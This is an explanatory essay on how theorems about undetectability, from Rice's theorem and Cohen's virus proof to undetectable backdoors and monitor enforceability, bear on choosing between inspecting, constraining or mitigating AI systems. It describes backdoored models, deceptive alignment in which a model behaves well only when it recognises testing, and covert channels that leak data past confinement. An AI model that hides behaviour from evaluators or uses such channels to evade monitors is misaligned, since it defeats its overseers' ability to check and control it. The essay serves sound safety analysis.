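# What limits on detecting bad behaviour imply for AI alignment strategy

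## Detecting bad behaviour and limiting what a system can do

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to use its abilities in line with what people intend or value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a propensity, something a system tends to do. Propensities are hard to observe directly, so people must infer them from tests, from the system's internal workings or from its record in use. Computer scientists have proved a series of theorems, the oldest from 1953, about how far such inference can go. Researchers disagree about what the theorems imply for strategy, particularly whether they are a reason to shift effort from judging AI systems to limiting what those systems can do.

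*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that illustrates the whole subject. A bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier that takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and returns "approve" or "refuse". The bank did not watch the training and has no particular reason to trust the firm, but it must decide whether to use the finished model.

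The three kinds of response are inspection, constraint and mitigation. Inspection means judging whether the model is safe by testing it, reading its code or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or monitoring its inputs and outputs. Constraint means limiting what the model can do or know, so that safety does not depend on that judgement. A bank might let the model decide only small loans and give it no power to release money. Sandboxing, which Bengio and colleagues describe as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, is a form of constraint. Mitigation means changing or wrapping the model so that a hidden fault does no harm, without deciding whether the fault is there. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each loan application and averaging the model's answers, so that a tiny doctored detail no longer changes the decision, provided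 the noise is larger than the doctoring.

Some measures both detect bad behaviour and limit what a system can do. A filter that refuses suspicious applications limits the model, but only when inspection flags an application, so any limit on what inspection can detect also limits the filter.

### What may be hidden, and where to look for it

The bank can easily check the model's accuracy by setting aside some past applications with known outcomes, running the model on them and counting the errors. But the bank learns very little from this test about how the model handles inputs that typical customers never submit, and a dishonest firm can exploit that by adding a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on special inputs, called triggers, and normally on almost all others. The firm keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter a few details in any customer's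 profile, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. It could then sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues formalise a backdoor as two procedures. The first produces the model and the key, and the second uses the key to turn a given input into a nearby one on which the model's answer flips.

A model can also hide bad behaviour without anyone having planted a backdoor. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and testing because it recognises them, and would behave differently elsewhere. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research organisation, treats this as a special kind of backdoor. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ordinary training replaces the malicious firm, and the trigger is a clue that the model has left its training environment. *On the Impossibility of Separating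 Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) uses "deceptive alignment" more broadly, for any system that appears aligned but is not genuinely so, often strategically, whether to avoid detection, satisfy its training objective or manipulate its overseers.

How much the bank can find out depends on its access to the model. With black-box access, such as when it rents the model over the internet, it can query the model but cannot see the weights or code. White-box access gives it the model's full description, including the weights. Security researchers often use these terms for an attacker's access, but here they refer to the detector's. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model, so a proof that white-box detection fails is stronger than a proof that black-box detection fails.

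Static detection means deciding whether a model is bad by examining it before use, without reference to a particular input. Runtime detection, which ARC calls dynamic, means deciding whether a particular input triggers bad behaviour in a given model. The runtime task can be easier because the dishonest customer's application contains the trigger, so the bank doesn't have to search for it. But the bank needs an answer for every application before it pays out the money.

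### Three grounds on which detection can be impossible

Some yes-or-no questions are undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers them correctly, in finite time, for every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that the same difficulty applies to every semantic property (a property of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written) that some programs have and others lack. Faster computers do not help, but narrowing the class of programs can. The bank's model already belongs to a narrow class, because it is a fixed network that reads a form of fixed length and always returns an answer. If the bank can say which applications the model should refuse, testing every possible form would show whether it ever approves one of them.

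That procedure takes too long. A form with 300 yes-or-no boxes can be filled in about 10⁹⁰ ways, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods work for particular models, and complexity theory studies whether any fast method works for all of them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects the known answers. One is a 2017 result that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, distinguishes this from undecidability. He uses "unverifiability" as an umbrella term because the safety of one fixed, finite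 system is decidable, though intractable in the worst case.

Many "too slow" results rest on a cryptographic assumption that some task, such as forging a digital signature, would take any realistic computer far too long. The proof shows that a fast, working detector could be used to do that task quickly. If the task is as hard as cryptographers believe, no such detector can exist.

In other cases the evidence does not contain the answer. Suppose the bank has only black-box access and submits 10,000 test applications. A clean model and a copy that differs from it only on one application outside those 10,000 would give the same answers to every test, so the bank must reach the same verdict on both, however much computing it spends on studying the answers. Gumbau Mezquita proves a version of this for any verifier that sees only a fixed window of inputs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language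 Models* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for language models that can recognise an evaluation, which is that a finite number of interactions cannot establish which of several hypotheses about the model's underlying alignment is true. It proposes getting different evidence through access to the model's internals and tools for interpreting them. A limit on one form of inspection can therefore be a reason to use another form, and not necessarily a reason to constrain the system.

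### Telling two distributions apart

Several of the theorems are about two distributions of models. Training usually starts from random weights, so the model an honest firm delivers is a draw from one distribution, and the model a dishonest firm delivers is a draw from another. The bank has one model and wants to know which distribution it came from.

How well it could possibly do depends on the total variation distance between the two. To compute it, take every possible outcome x, find the difference between the probabilities that the distributions P and Q assign to it, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum:

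δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance δ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Tulsiani (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* that this distance limits detection. The rate at which a test raises the alarm on draws from P can differ from its rate on draws from Q by at most δ, and the best test achieves that difference.

Suppose someone picks either a fair coin or one that lands heads 52% of the time, with even odds, and tosses it once. The two coins' probabilities differ by 0.02 for heads and by 0.02 for tails, so the distance δ between them is 0.02. An observer does best by guessing "biased" on heads and "fair" on tails. That guess is right 52% of the time if the coin is biased and 50% of the time if it is fair, or 51% overall. In general, the best single-sample guess from even odds is right with probability ½ + δ/2,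 and extra computing power does not raise that probability.

Extra tosses make the two coins easier to tell apart. Tulsiani shows that any method that identifies each coin correctly at least 90% of the time needs at least 8/(25ε²) tosses, where ε is the difference in the chance of heads. For ε = 0.02 that is 800 tosses, and simply counting heads takes roughly 4,100. When the question is how the bank's model came about, the bank has only one draw, because the firm delivered one model and querying it repeatedly doesn't add another.

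Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable when they are so close that even someone with unlimited computing power could do barely better than guessing which one a sample came from. The usual definition has a size parameter n, such as the length of a secret key, and requires the distance between the distributions to shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. A distance of 0.02 would not usually qualify.

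Computational indistinguishability puts the same demand on the gap between alarm rates, but counts only tests with a realistic running time. In the definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use, for every algorithm A that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by some fixed power of n) and may use randomness,

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Pₙ] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Qₙ]| ≤ n^(−ω(1)),

where the right-hand side is the standard notation for "shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n".

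Two distributions can be statistically far apart even when no realistic detector can tell them apart. A generator that stretches a random 128-bit key into a 256-bit string can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. The statistical distance between its output and truly random strings is therefore almost exactly 1, and a detector with unlimited time could list every string the generator can produce and check against the list. But if the generator is good, no realistic detector does noticeably better than guessing. For the bank, this is the difference between weights with no trace of tampering and weights with a trace that no realistic detector can find. The second case also depends on the unproven assumption that the underlying cryptographic problems are hard.

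### Questions to put to a theorem

"Detection is impossible" can therefore mean quite different things, and four questions sort most of them out.

1. Which systems does the theorem cover? It may concern all computer programs, or all networks of a certain size, or the output of one training method. Breadth can mislead here, because a theorem about a broad class usually establishes only that the class contains some hard case. Großmann concedes that the results he cites are worst-case results and "do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify".

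2. Who chose the system: nature, training or an adversary? A firm that wants to cheat the bank can search for the hardest case and build it. Whether ordinary training would ever arrive there is a separate matter. Ball and colleagues describe the language models in their own main theorem as contrived and deliberately pathological. ARC puts the dilemma for theorists well: an adversary with no constraints always wins, and any particular constraint that one imposes on the adversary may be unrealistic.

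3. What access and how much computing power does the detector have? Queries, weights, training data and a record of the training run are all different kinds of evidence, and a proof that assumes one of them may fail when the detector has another. In ARC's own impossibility result the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could spot the backdoor easily. ARC takes this as a hint that information about how a model was trained might make detection feasible again.

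4. Does "detect" mean certainty in every case, or doing better than chance? An undecidability theorem rules out only the perfect detector. It is compatible with a detector that gives the right verdict on every model the bank will ever buy. An indistinguishability theorem is far harsher, since it rules out even a modest advantage over guessing, but it applies only to the particular pair of distributions that the proof constructs.

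### Two inferences from the same theorems

Some writers argue that if no procedure can certify that a general system is safe, safety has to come from restricting the system. Gumbau Mezquita states this conclusion most strongly. He lists measures such as a rigid monitor around the AI agent, a short planning horizon and isolation from outside networks, and calls them "mandatory structural sacrifices rather than temporary patches" because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. Goldwasser and colleagues more cautiously conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. They call for work on ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them, which supports mitigation more than constraint.

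This inference rests on the view that safety work must bound the worst outcomes rather than the average ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues for this view, under which a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. A bank that processed a million applications at that rate would have a thousand failures, and a dishonest firm could arrange for them to occur where they were most profitable. Großmann also holds that worst-case analysis is the right tool for anyone who wants a general guarantee.

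One could instead infer that the theorems have little bearing on practice. Most people who deploy a model only need a procedure that works on that model, and they can often choose a model that is easy to check or ask for better evidence. A hard case that only a cryptographer could build may never turn up in an ordinary training run. ARC agrees that its own construction is rather unlikely to arise by accident. But it adds that most trained networks are already largely opaque to the people who try to understand them, and that researchers should therefore treat this kind of obscurity as a possible problem in practice too.

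## Computer viruses: undecidable detection and enforceable rules

The computer virus is the oldest case in which a proof about detection applied to a practical security problem. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Fred Cohen had the idea on 3 November 1983 and wrote a working example for a shared Unix machine in eight hours. In all five authorised trials, the virus gained full control of the system, on average in under 30 minutes and once in under five. It exploited no bugs. An infected program runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, so each new user who ran one let the virus infect more files.

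Fixing bugs would not have stopped such a virus. Cohen proved that no algorithm can carry out the obvious defence of examining programs and refusing the infected ones without making mistakes.

### The contradictory virus

The proof takes only a few lines in Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). Suppose that someone has a perfect detector, D. Given the text of any program, D stops after a finite time and returns "virus" if the program would infect others and "clean" if it would not. Cohen makes D a part of a new program, contradictory-virus, which does the following when it runs:

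1. Run D on the text of contradictory-virus.
2. If D returns "clean", infect another program, and do damage if some chosen condition holds.
3. If D returns "virus", skip the infection.
4. Either way, carry on with the normal work of the host program.

Step 1 is possible because D is itself a program, which anyone can copy into another program, and because a virus already needs access to its own text to copy itself. By assumption, D always stops and returns either "clean" or "virus", so the program gets past this step. If D returns "clean", the program infects another one, so it is a virus and D was wrong. If D returns "virus", the program skips the infection and does only its host's ordinary work, so it is not a virus and D was wrong again. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to every supposedly perfect detector.

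However, each detector fails on a program that contains that particular detector. Another detector could classify this contradictory-virus correctly but would fail on a different one. The mistake may also do little harm. If D returns "virus", it has misclassified a harmless program with a dormant infection routine, and few users would miss such a program.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), Evans proves the same result without the trick of including the detector. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then infects a file. The new program infects the file only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem. This argument fails if P infects files itself and then runs forever, so Evans redirects everything P writes to a temporary copy of the files, which disappears when P ends. Rice's theorem extends the conclusion from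 infection to other kinds of behaviour.

Viruses can also change their text from copy to copy. Cohen describes a virus that inserts random, useless statements between the necessary ones, and proves that no algorithm can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. His proof uses two versions that each run the comparison procedure on the pair. They print different things if it returns "equivalent" and behave identically if it returns "different", so the procedure is wrong in both cases. *Metamorphism* (2026), a mathematical study of viruses that rewrite their own code, treats detection and evolution as separate problems and credits Cohen with proving both undecidable.

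### Cohen's case for constraint

Cohen based his case for constraint on an analysis of how infection spreads; the undecidability proof alone would not have justified it. In his account, a virus needs sharing, so that information passes between users; transitivity, so that whoever receives information can pass it on; and generality of interpretation, so that a recipient can run received data as a program. Where all three are present, an infection can reach everyone whom information can reach. The only systems with any prospect of protection are therefore those that have no sharing, limit both sharing and transitivity, or cannot run received data as general programs. The undecidability proof shows that precise detection cannot replace these limits.

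The limits also block harmless sharing. Cohen calls total isolation the only provably safe policy of the time, but usually an unacceptable one, because users lose the benefit of other people's work. A milder policy could make information unusable after it has changed hands a set number of times. But tracing exactly which information has influenced which file is NP-complete, so a practical system has to overestimate that influence. Each overestimate denies a user another file they could safely have had, and over time the system moves towards isolation.

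A constraint also protects only against what it forbids. In 1984 Cohen tested a virus on a system with the Bell–LaPadula rules, a military scheme under which users cannot read material above their clearance or write to levels below it. The virus moved from a lower security level to a higher one without breaking any rule, because the rules are meant to stop secrets from reaching lower levels and allow programs to move up.

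The example virus in Cohen's 1984 text marks each infected file with the first line 1234567 so that it doesn't infect the file twice. A modified "run" command that refuses files with that first line stops this virus completely, until an attacker who knows about the command changes the mark to 123456. Although some detector can catch any particular virus, no detector catches every virus. Cohen still suggested using detection to catch many viruses, while accepting false alarms and some misses. For instance, a system could report events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold.

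### Checking one branch at a time

In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, Bergstra and Ponse (2004) traced the contradiction to the fact that the detector's answer changes the behaviour it describes. They model a program as a series of actions, some harmless and some hazardous. At a fork, the program can call a tool and choose a branch based on the result. A tool that forecasts hazards for the whole program fails even on a tiny program that stops if the forecast is "hazard" and otherwise commits the hazard. This failure does not depend on unlimited memory or endless running times.

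They replace the forecast with a check on a single branch. At a fork between P and Q, the tool returns "ok" if P is secure, and the program runs P. Otherwise the program runs Q. Suppose P is the infecting branch of Cohen's virus and Q is the host's ordinary work. The tool finds the infection in P and returns "not ok", so the program runs Q. The answer stays correct because P contains the infection whether or not the program runs it.

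The tool sets the loaded program aside and tries P in its place until P finishes, calls an outside device or reaches a hazard. If P reaches a hazard, the tool backtracks and Q runs. Bergstra and Ponse prove that this works for all "regular" behaviours, meaning those that a finite table of states and transitions can describe, and that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the table. The question remains decidable if the program has a stack, a form of memory that gives access only to the most recent item. It becomes undecidable again if the program has an unlimited tape, as Turing machines do, or if failing to halt counts as a hazard.

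The result is sound, but it covers less than the title suggests. The check treats a call to an outside device as the end of its task, so a program could fetch something from the network first and do its damage afterwards. The tool also doesn't examine the fallback branch Q. And a malicious author has no reason to put the check into a program, so somebody else has to insert it at every fork and make the program obey the result, which already amounts to enforcing a rule on the program.

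*Formalization of malware through process calculi* (2009) also looks for restricted classes of programs in which self-replication stays decidable, and describes two uses for the decision procedure. An analyst can find malware by checking different programs against a fixed computer system, or test constraints by varying the system to find versions in which a known virus cannot spread.

### What antivirus practice did

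Antivirus companies kept selling scanners. A basic scanner searches files for the patterns of known viruses, as Cohen's modified "run" command does, but its list of patterns is much longer. Virus writers responded by varying and disguising their code and by moving into new kinds of file. Nachenberg's *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (1997) reports viruses made entirely of macros, the small programs users can embed in documents. A word processor that runs macros has the generality of interpretation Cohen warned about, even though its users think of the files as data.

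Scanners make mistakes, and Evans explains that vendors balance false alarms, which annoy customers, against missed viruses. Even a virus designed to defeat scanners may still be detectable. *Using mobile agent results to create hard-to-detect computer viruses* (2012) constructs viruses whose code has no fixed pattern and whose run-time behaviour is hard to recognise, and describes how to catch each of them. The defender lets a test program become infected, runs it in a protected environment and points it at a suspect file. If the virus does not infect the file, the file is probably infected already.

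Alongside scanners, the industry came to rely on measures that do not depend on recognising a virus. The paper on hard-to-detect viruses calls digital signatures the best protection. A signature lets a computer check who issued a program and whether anyone has altered it since, both of which are easy to decide. It does not protect against a trusted publisher who signs a harmful program.

The machines that Cohen infected already had permissions, but these were assigned to users, and a virus runs with its user's permissions. Finer permissions give each program only the access its task requires. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), connects such rules with the principle of least privilege, which dates from 1975 and limits users in the same way as programs. Sandboxes apply the principle to untrusted code. In the version Schneider describes, a tool inserts instructions into a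 program before it runs. These check or change memory addresses so that the program never accesses memory outside its own area.

Evans's proof contains a crude sandbox. The proof required turning an arbitrary program into one that certainly does not infect anything, which Evans did by sending all its file changes to a temporary copy. A simple algorithm can therefore stop any program from being a virus, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is one. However, this sandbox also prevents programs from saving their work, so a useful version would have to allow some changes and block others.

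### Halting a program at the forbidden step

A monitor runs alongside a program, checks each step just before the program takes it, and halts the program if the step would break a rule. Firewalls and the access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor can enforce rules that no one could check in advance. For example, a rule might forbid a program from ever writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Deciding beforehand whether an arbitrary program will ever write there is as hard as the halting problem, but the monitor only has to halt the program when it is about to do so.

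Cohen's contradictory virus causes no paradox for a monitor that forbids writing to other program files. If the detector D returns "clean", the program tries to infect another file and the monitor stops it. If D returns "virus", the program doesn't try. The rule holds in both cases without anyone having to classify the program.

Schneider worked out which rules a monitor of this kind can possibly enforce. Write σ for a run of a program, finite or infinite, and σ[..i] for its first i steps. Let ok(σ) be true if the run is acceptable. An enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

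1. The rule judges each run by itself. A program complies exactly when ok(σ) is true for every run σ it can produce.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If ok(τ) is false for a finite run τ, it is false for every run that begins with τ.
3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps. If ok(σ) is false, then ok(σ[..i]) is false for some finite i.

The second condition is needed because the monitor has no information about future steps. A program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow a run that already breaks the rule on the chance that later steps will correct it. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so any violation can be identified at a definite point in a run. The term comes from program verification and is much narrower than "AI safety". Schneider's theorem is that no monitor of this kind can enforce a rule that is not a safety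 property.

"Every paying customer eventually receives the service" is not a safety property, because the service might still arrive after any finite delay. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken the money from doing anything except serving the customer, but it cannot make the seller serve.

A small automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads the program's steps, can act as the monitor for a safety property. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after reading a file. For a single secret file it looks like this:

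```
                reads the secret file
  [ NOT READ ] ----------------------> [ READ ]

  NOT READ (start):  any other step    -> allow, stay here
  READ:              a send            -> halt the program
                     any other step    -> allow, stay here
```

This monitor needs one bit of memory. It does not check why the program read the file or what the message contains, so it also blocks a harmless request for the time of day.

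Its simplicity depends on assumptions that Schneider spells out. The program must be unable to tamper with the monitor or the record of its own steps. The monitor must be able to halt the program. The label "send" must cover every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. Someone has to find them all, and the theorem doesn't show how.

A monitor that can halt a program still cannot enforce every safety property. The rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds is a safety property, because its violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot halt the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), account for this by separating actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe. In their examples, a clock ticks once per time unit. A monitor can enforce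 a ban on logging in for three time units after a failed attempt, because it can observe the failure, count the ticks and block any login that comes too early. It cannot enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. If there has been no delivery by the third tick, the system has not yet broken the rule, so the monitor has no grounds for halting it, and the monitor cannot block the fourth tick, which completes the violation.

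In Basin and colleagues' theory, a rule is enforceable exactly when every run it forbids contains a blockable action after which the run can't comply, however it continues. Checking whether a rule meets this condition can be hard. For rules that a finite automaton can describe, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so in practice the worst cases may take far too long. The question is undecidable for rules written as context-free grammars, which can describe more rules than finite automata can.

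### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compare monitors with two other ways of enforcing a rule. Static analysis, in which they include ordinary virus scanners, accepts or rejects a program before it runs. Program rewriting changes the program before it runs so that it obeys the rule.

| Method | What it does | Rules it can enforce | Example |
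|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Accepts or rejects a program in advance | Rules that an algorithm can decide for every program | Halts within 100 steps |
| Monitoring | Intervenes during the run | Rules whose violations show in finite time and leave room to intervene | Never writes to the boot sector |
| Rewriting | Alters the program in advance | Nearly all of the above, and some rules that no monitor can enforce | Behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

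Static analysis is a form of inspection, so Cohen's limit applies to it directly. It can still help with an undecidable rule by enforcing a stricter, decidable one. For example, to ensure that programs halt, an analyser could accept only those that halt within 100 steps, but it would then reject many slower programs that also halt. Hamlen and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce every rule that static analysis can, by doing the analysis as soon as the program loads. They do not conclude that monitoring is always better, since a monitor slows the program down and may discover a violation late in a long computation that someone then has to undo.

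They also correct Schneider's earlier account, which included rules that no real monitor can enforce. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back by force. A program reports that it has finished, and the service lends the resource to another. A monitor can detect the first program using the resource again, but by then two programs hold it. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when the first program reports that it has finished, whether it will ever use the resource again, which is the halting problem again. Monitoring avoids the need for prediction only when the monitor can still act in time once the program attempts the forbidden step.

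Rewriting can enforce some rules that monitoring cannot, because a rewriter does not have to detect violations. Hamlen and colleagues require that a rewriter's output always obey the rule, and that it be equivalent to the original program if the original already obeyed the rule. Suppose that a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret from untrusted programs. A program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were absent. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. A rewriter can change the program so that every listing of the directory omits the file. Programs that would have reacted to the file no longer can, and the others behave as before, without anyone having to determine which programs would have broken the rule.

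This is mitigation, like the noise added to the loan applications. But no rewriter can enforce the rule "halts on at least one input" while preserving the set of inputs on which a compliant program halts, because such a rewriter could be used to decide an undecidable question. How much rewriting can achieve also depends on what counts as equivalent, and Hamlen and colleagues remark that real rewriting tools mostly don't state their definitions of equivalence.

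### Information flow and the confinement problem

The secret-file rule restricts what an untrusted program can learn, and rules that restrict the flow of information are not safety properties. Suppose a program with access to a secret sends the message "noon". It has leaked something if it would have sent "midnight" for a different secret, but nothing if it would have sent "noon" whatever the secret was. The run looks the same in both cases, so no monitor that judges runs one at a time can tell them apart. As Schneider points out, monitors said to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading. A stricter rule guarantees the original one, but it can also forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case all runs.

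Even a strict ban on sending covers only the channels that its author thought of. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this difficulty a decade before Cohen's virus. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can deny the program access to other files and forbid it to send messages, but it may still be able to encode data in the amount of the bill that the owner receives. It can also open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file. Or it can alternate between heavy computation and heavy disk use, so that a program running at the same time can measure the effect on the machine's speed.

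Lampson calls a channel covert if nobody intended it to carry information, such as the load on the machine. Other activity on the machine adds noise, but a program can still get a message through with suitable coding as long as it has any effect on performance. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that such a channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Removing every bug would therefore leave most covert channels open.

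Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would solve the problem, but Lampson considers such total isolation impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. He proposes that the customer fix in advance what goes into the bill and how the program may load the machine. The operating system would then make the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. A less demanding option is to tolerate the leak and limit its rate. At one bit per second, a program would need about two minutes to leak a 128-bit key, but some 250 years to leak a gigabyte. All of this requires a list of the channels, and Lampson doubts that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

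### Harm as a forbidden action

Even a complete list of a program's possible actions would not include "harm", and infection is a poor substitute for it. Under Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. So is a program he sketches that spreads through a computer with the user's permission and compresses other programs, which could save more than half the space they occupy. A monitor that blocked all changes to program files would stop both along with malicious viruses.

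Evans gives the harder case of software that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker that the owner installed on purpose, or a nuisance that the user knowingly accepts in return for something else. The software can act identically in all three cases, which differ only in what the people concerned want. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a system that watches and restricts programs could not be perfect, and thinks the difficulty is defining malicious behaviour precisely without also forbidding useful behaviour. The results on monitors show that this view is too optimistic for some definitions, such as those that involve leaks or deadlines. It is right for rules like the one about the boot sector, where the remaining work is choosing the rules.

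The bank with the untrusted loan model could have a monitor refuse any payment above a fixed sum, because the payment order includes the amount. But the monitor couldn't selectively refuse loans that an honest model would have turned down, because the payment order doesn't identify them, and the bank bought the model to make that judgement.

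## Rice's theorem and the claim that AI safety cannot be verified

The proofs about virus detection use very little information about viruses. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same limit applies to almost anything else a program might do. "Never harms anyone" seems to be such a behaviour, and several writers have concluded that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI system. Everyone accepts the theorem, but people disagree about whether it covers AI systems as they are actually built, and whether safety requires the kind of verifier it rules out.

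### The theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on which inputs a program halts on and what it returns for them. "Returns the sum of its two inputs" is a semantic property, whereas "contains at most 100 instructions" depends on the program's code and can be checked by counting. According to the theorem, every semantic property is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do.

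The standard proof, which Gumbau Mezquita reproduces, shows that an algorithm for deciding such a property would also solve the halting problem. Suppose that an algorithm D decides property P. Let Loop be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that Loop lacks P. (If Loop has P, the same argument works for the opposite property, "lacks P", which D decides just as well.) Some program Q must have P, because otherwise no program would. To find out whether an arbitrary program T halts on an input I, write a new program N that does the following with any input y:

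1. Run T on I and discard the result.
2. Run Q on y and return its answer.

If T halts on I, then N reaches step 2 and behaves exactly like Q, so it has P. If T never halts on I, N never gets past step 1 and behaves like Loop, so it lacks P. Applying D to the text of N would therefore reveal whether T halts on I. No algorithm can do that for every T and I, so D cannot exist.

The difficulty also affects programs that always finish. For example, a program could add two whole numbers a and b, but first run some machine T for a steps and return one less than the sum if T has stopped by then. This program finishes on every input, but it adds correctly only if T never stops, so an algorithm that could check all such programs would again solve the halting problem. People who make calculators are unaffected, because they need one program that adds, not a procedure that checks every program.

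Rice's theorem also allows a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, show that such a verifier still misses cases that a person can prove. Suppose system A judges whether programs halt, and may abstain but is never wrong. They write a program that asks A whether that same program halts, runs forever if A answers "halts", and otherwise stops. A cannot answer "halts" without being wrong, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and prove that the program halts, but A cannot give that answer. As with Cohen's contradictory virus, someone has to build the missed program around the verifier.

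### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting problem to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They divide containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) decides whether running program R on input D would harm humans, where D may be as complex as the state of the world. Control(R, D) blocks the run if it would harm humans and otherwise allows it. They assume somebody has already expressed "harm" precisely in a programming language.

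Their proof uses a short program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans is a routine that harms people and finishes in finite time. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is an isolated calculation. HaltHarm therefore causes harm exactly when T halts on I, so a working Harm function would solve the halting problem. Evans's proof about viruses has the same structure, with infection in place of harm.

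This shows that the "harming problem" is undecidable for arbitrary programs. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and so run any program, and that its possible inputs include everything such a machine could run. They conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

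The added assumption is only that the system can run any program, but the proof needs it to actually run whatever program its input describes. If R ran HaltHarm on whatever T and I its input described, no algorithm could determine for every input whether R would do harm, even though R is a single fixed program. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program, within the limits of its memory, and its owner can still restrict it to approved ones.

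The definition of "contained" is also demanding, since control must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A strategy that blocks everything is easy to compute and prevents all harm, and it fails the definition only because it also blocks harmless runs. Alfonseca and colleagues object that such complete isolation would forgo the system's benefits. A less drastic option is a monitor that halts any program about to call HarmHumans. It would make HaltHarm safe for every T and I without predicting whether T halts, just as a monitor can protect the boot sector. This requires harm to be an identifiable operation, which the proof already assumes. Despite the paper's title, its theorem limits the prediction of harm, and so limits inspection much more than constraint.

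Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that containment may depend on how a machine computes as well as on its outputs. A program could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then behave exactly like a harmless program. Both would return the same outputs, but someone watching the memory could learn the secret from only one of them. Fox is right that containment in this sense is not a semantic property, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. But the HaltHarm proof does not use Rice's theorem. It would still work under Fox's definition with a program that runs T on I and then leaks a secret, as long as running T does not itself leak anything.

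Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. At the time of their paper, nobody knew which five-state machine was the busy beaver. The best candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, and people believed that about 40 other machines would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, produced a computer-checked proof that the candidate was the busy beaver. No algorithm can find the busy beaver for every size, but people can sometimes find it for a particular size with methods made for that size.

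### Arbitrary programs and one particular program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) the month after the containment paper appeared. The response accepts the proof but points out that engineers study particular programs. For example, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

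CSER also rejects the added assumption. Designers could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and such a system could still surpass people at every task people routinely face. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but people choose which calculations to do for reasons that others can often follow. Designers can also write code that is easier to check. CSER cites formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification and has succeeded for an operating system.

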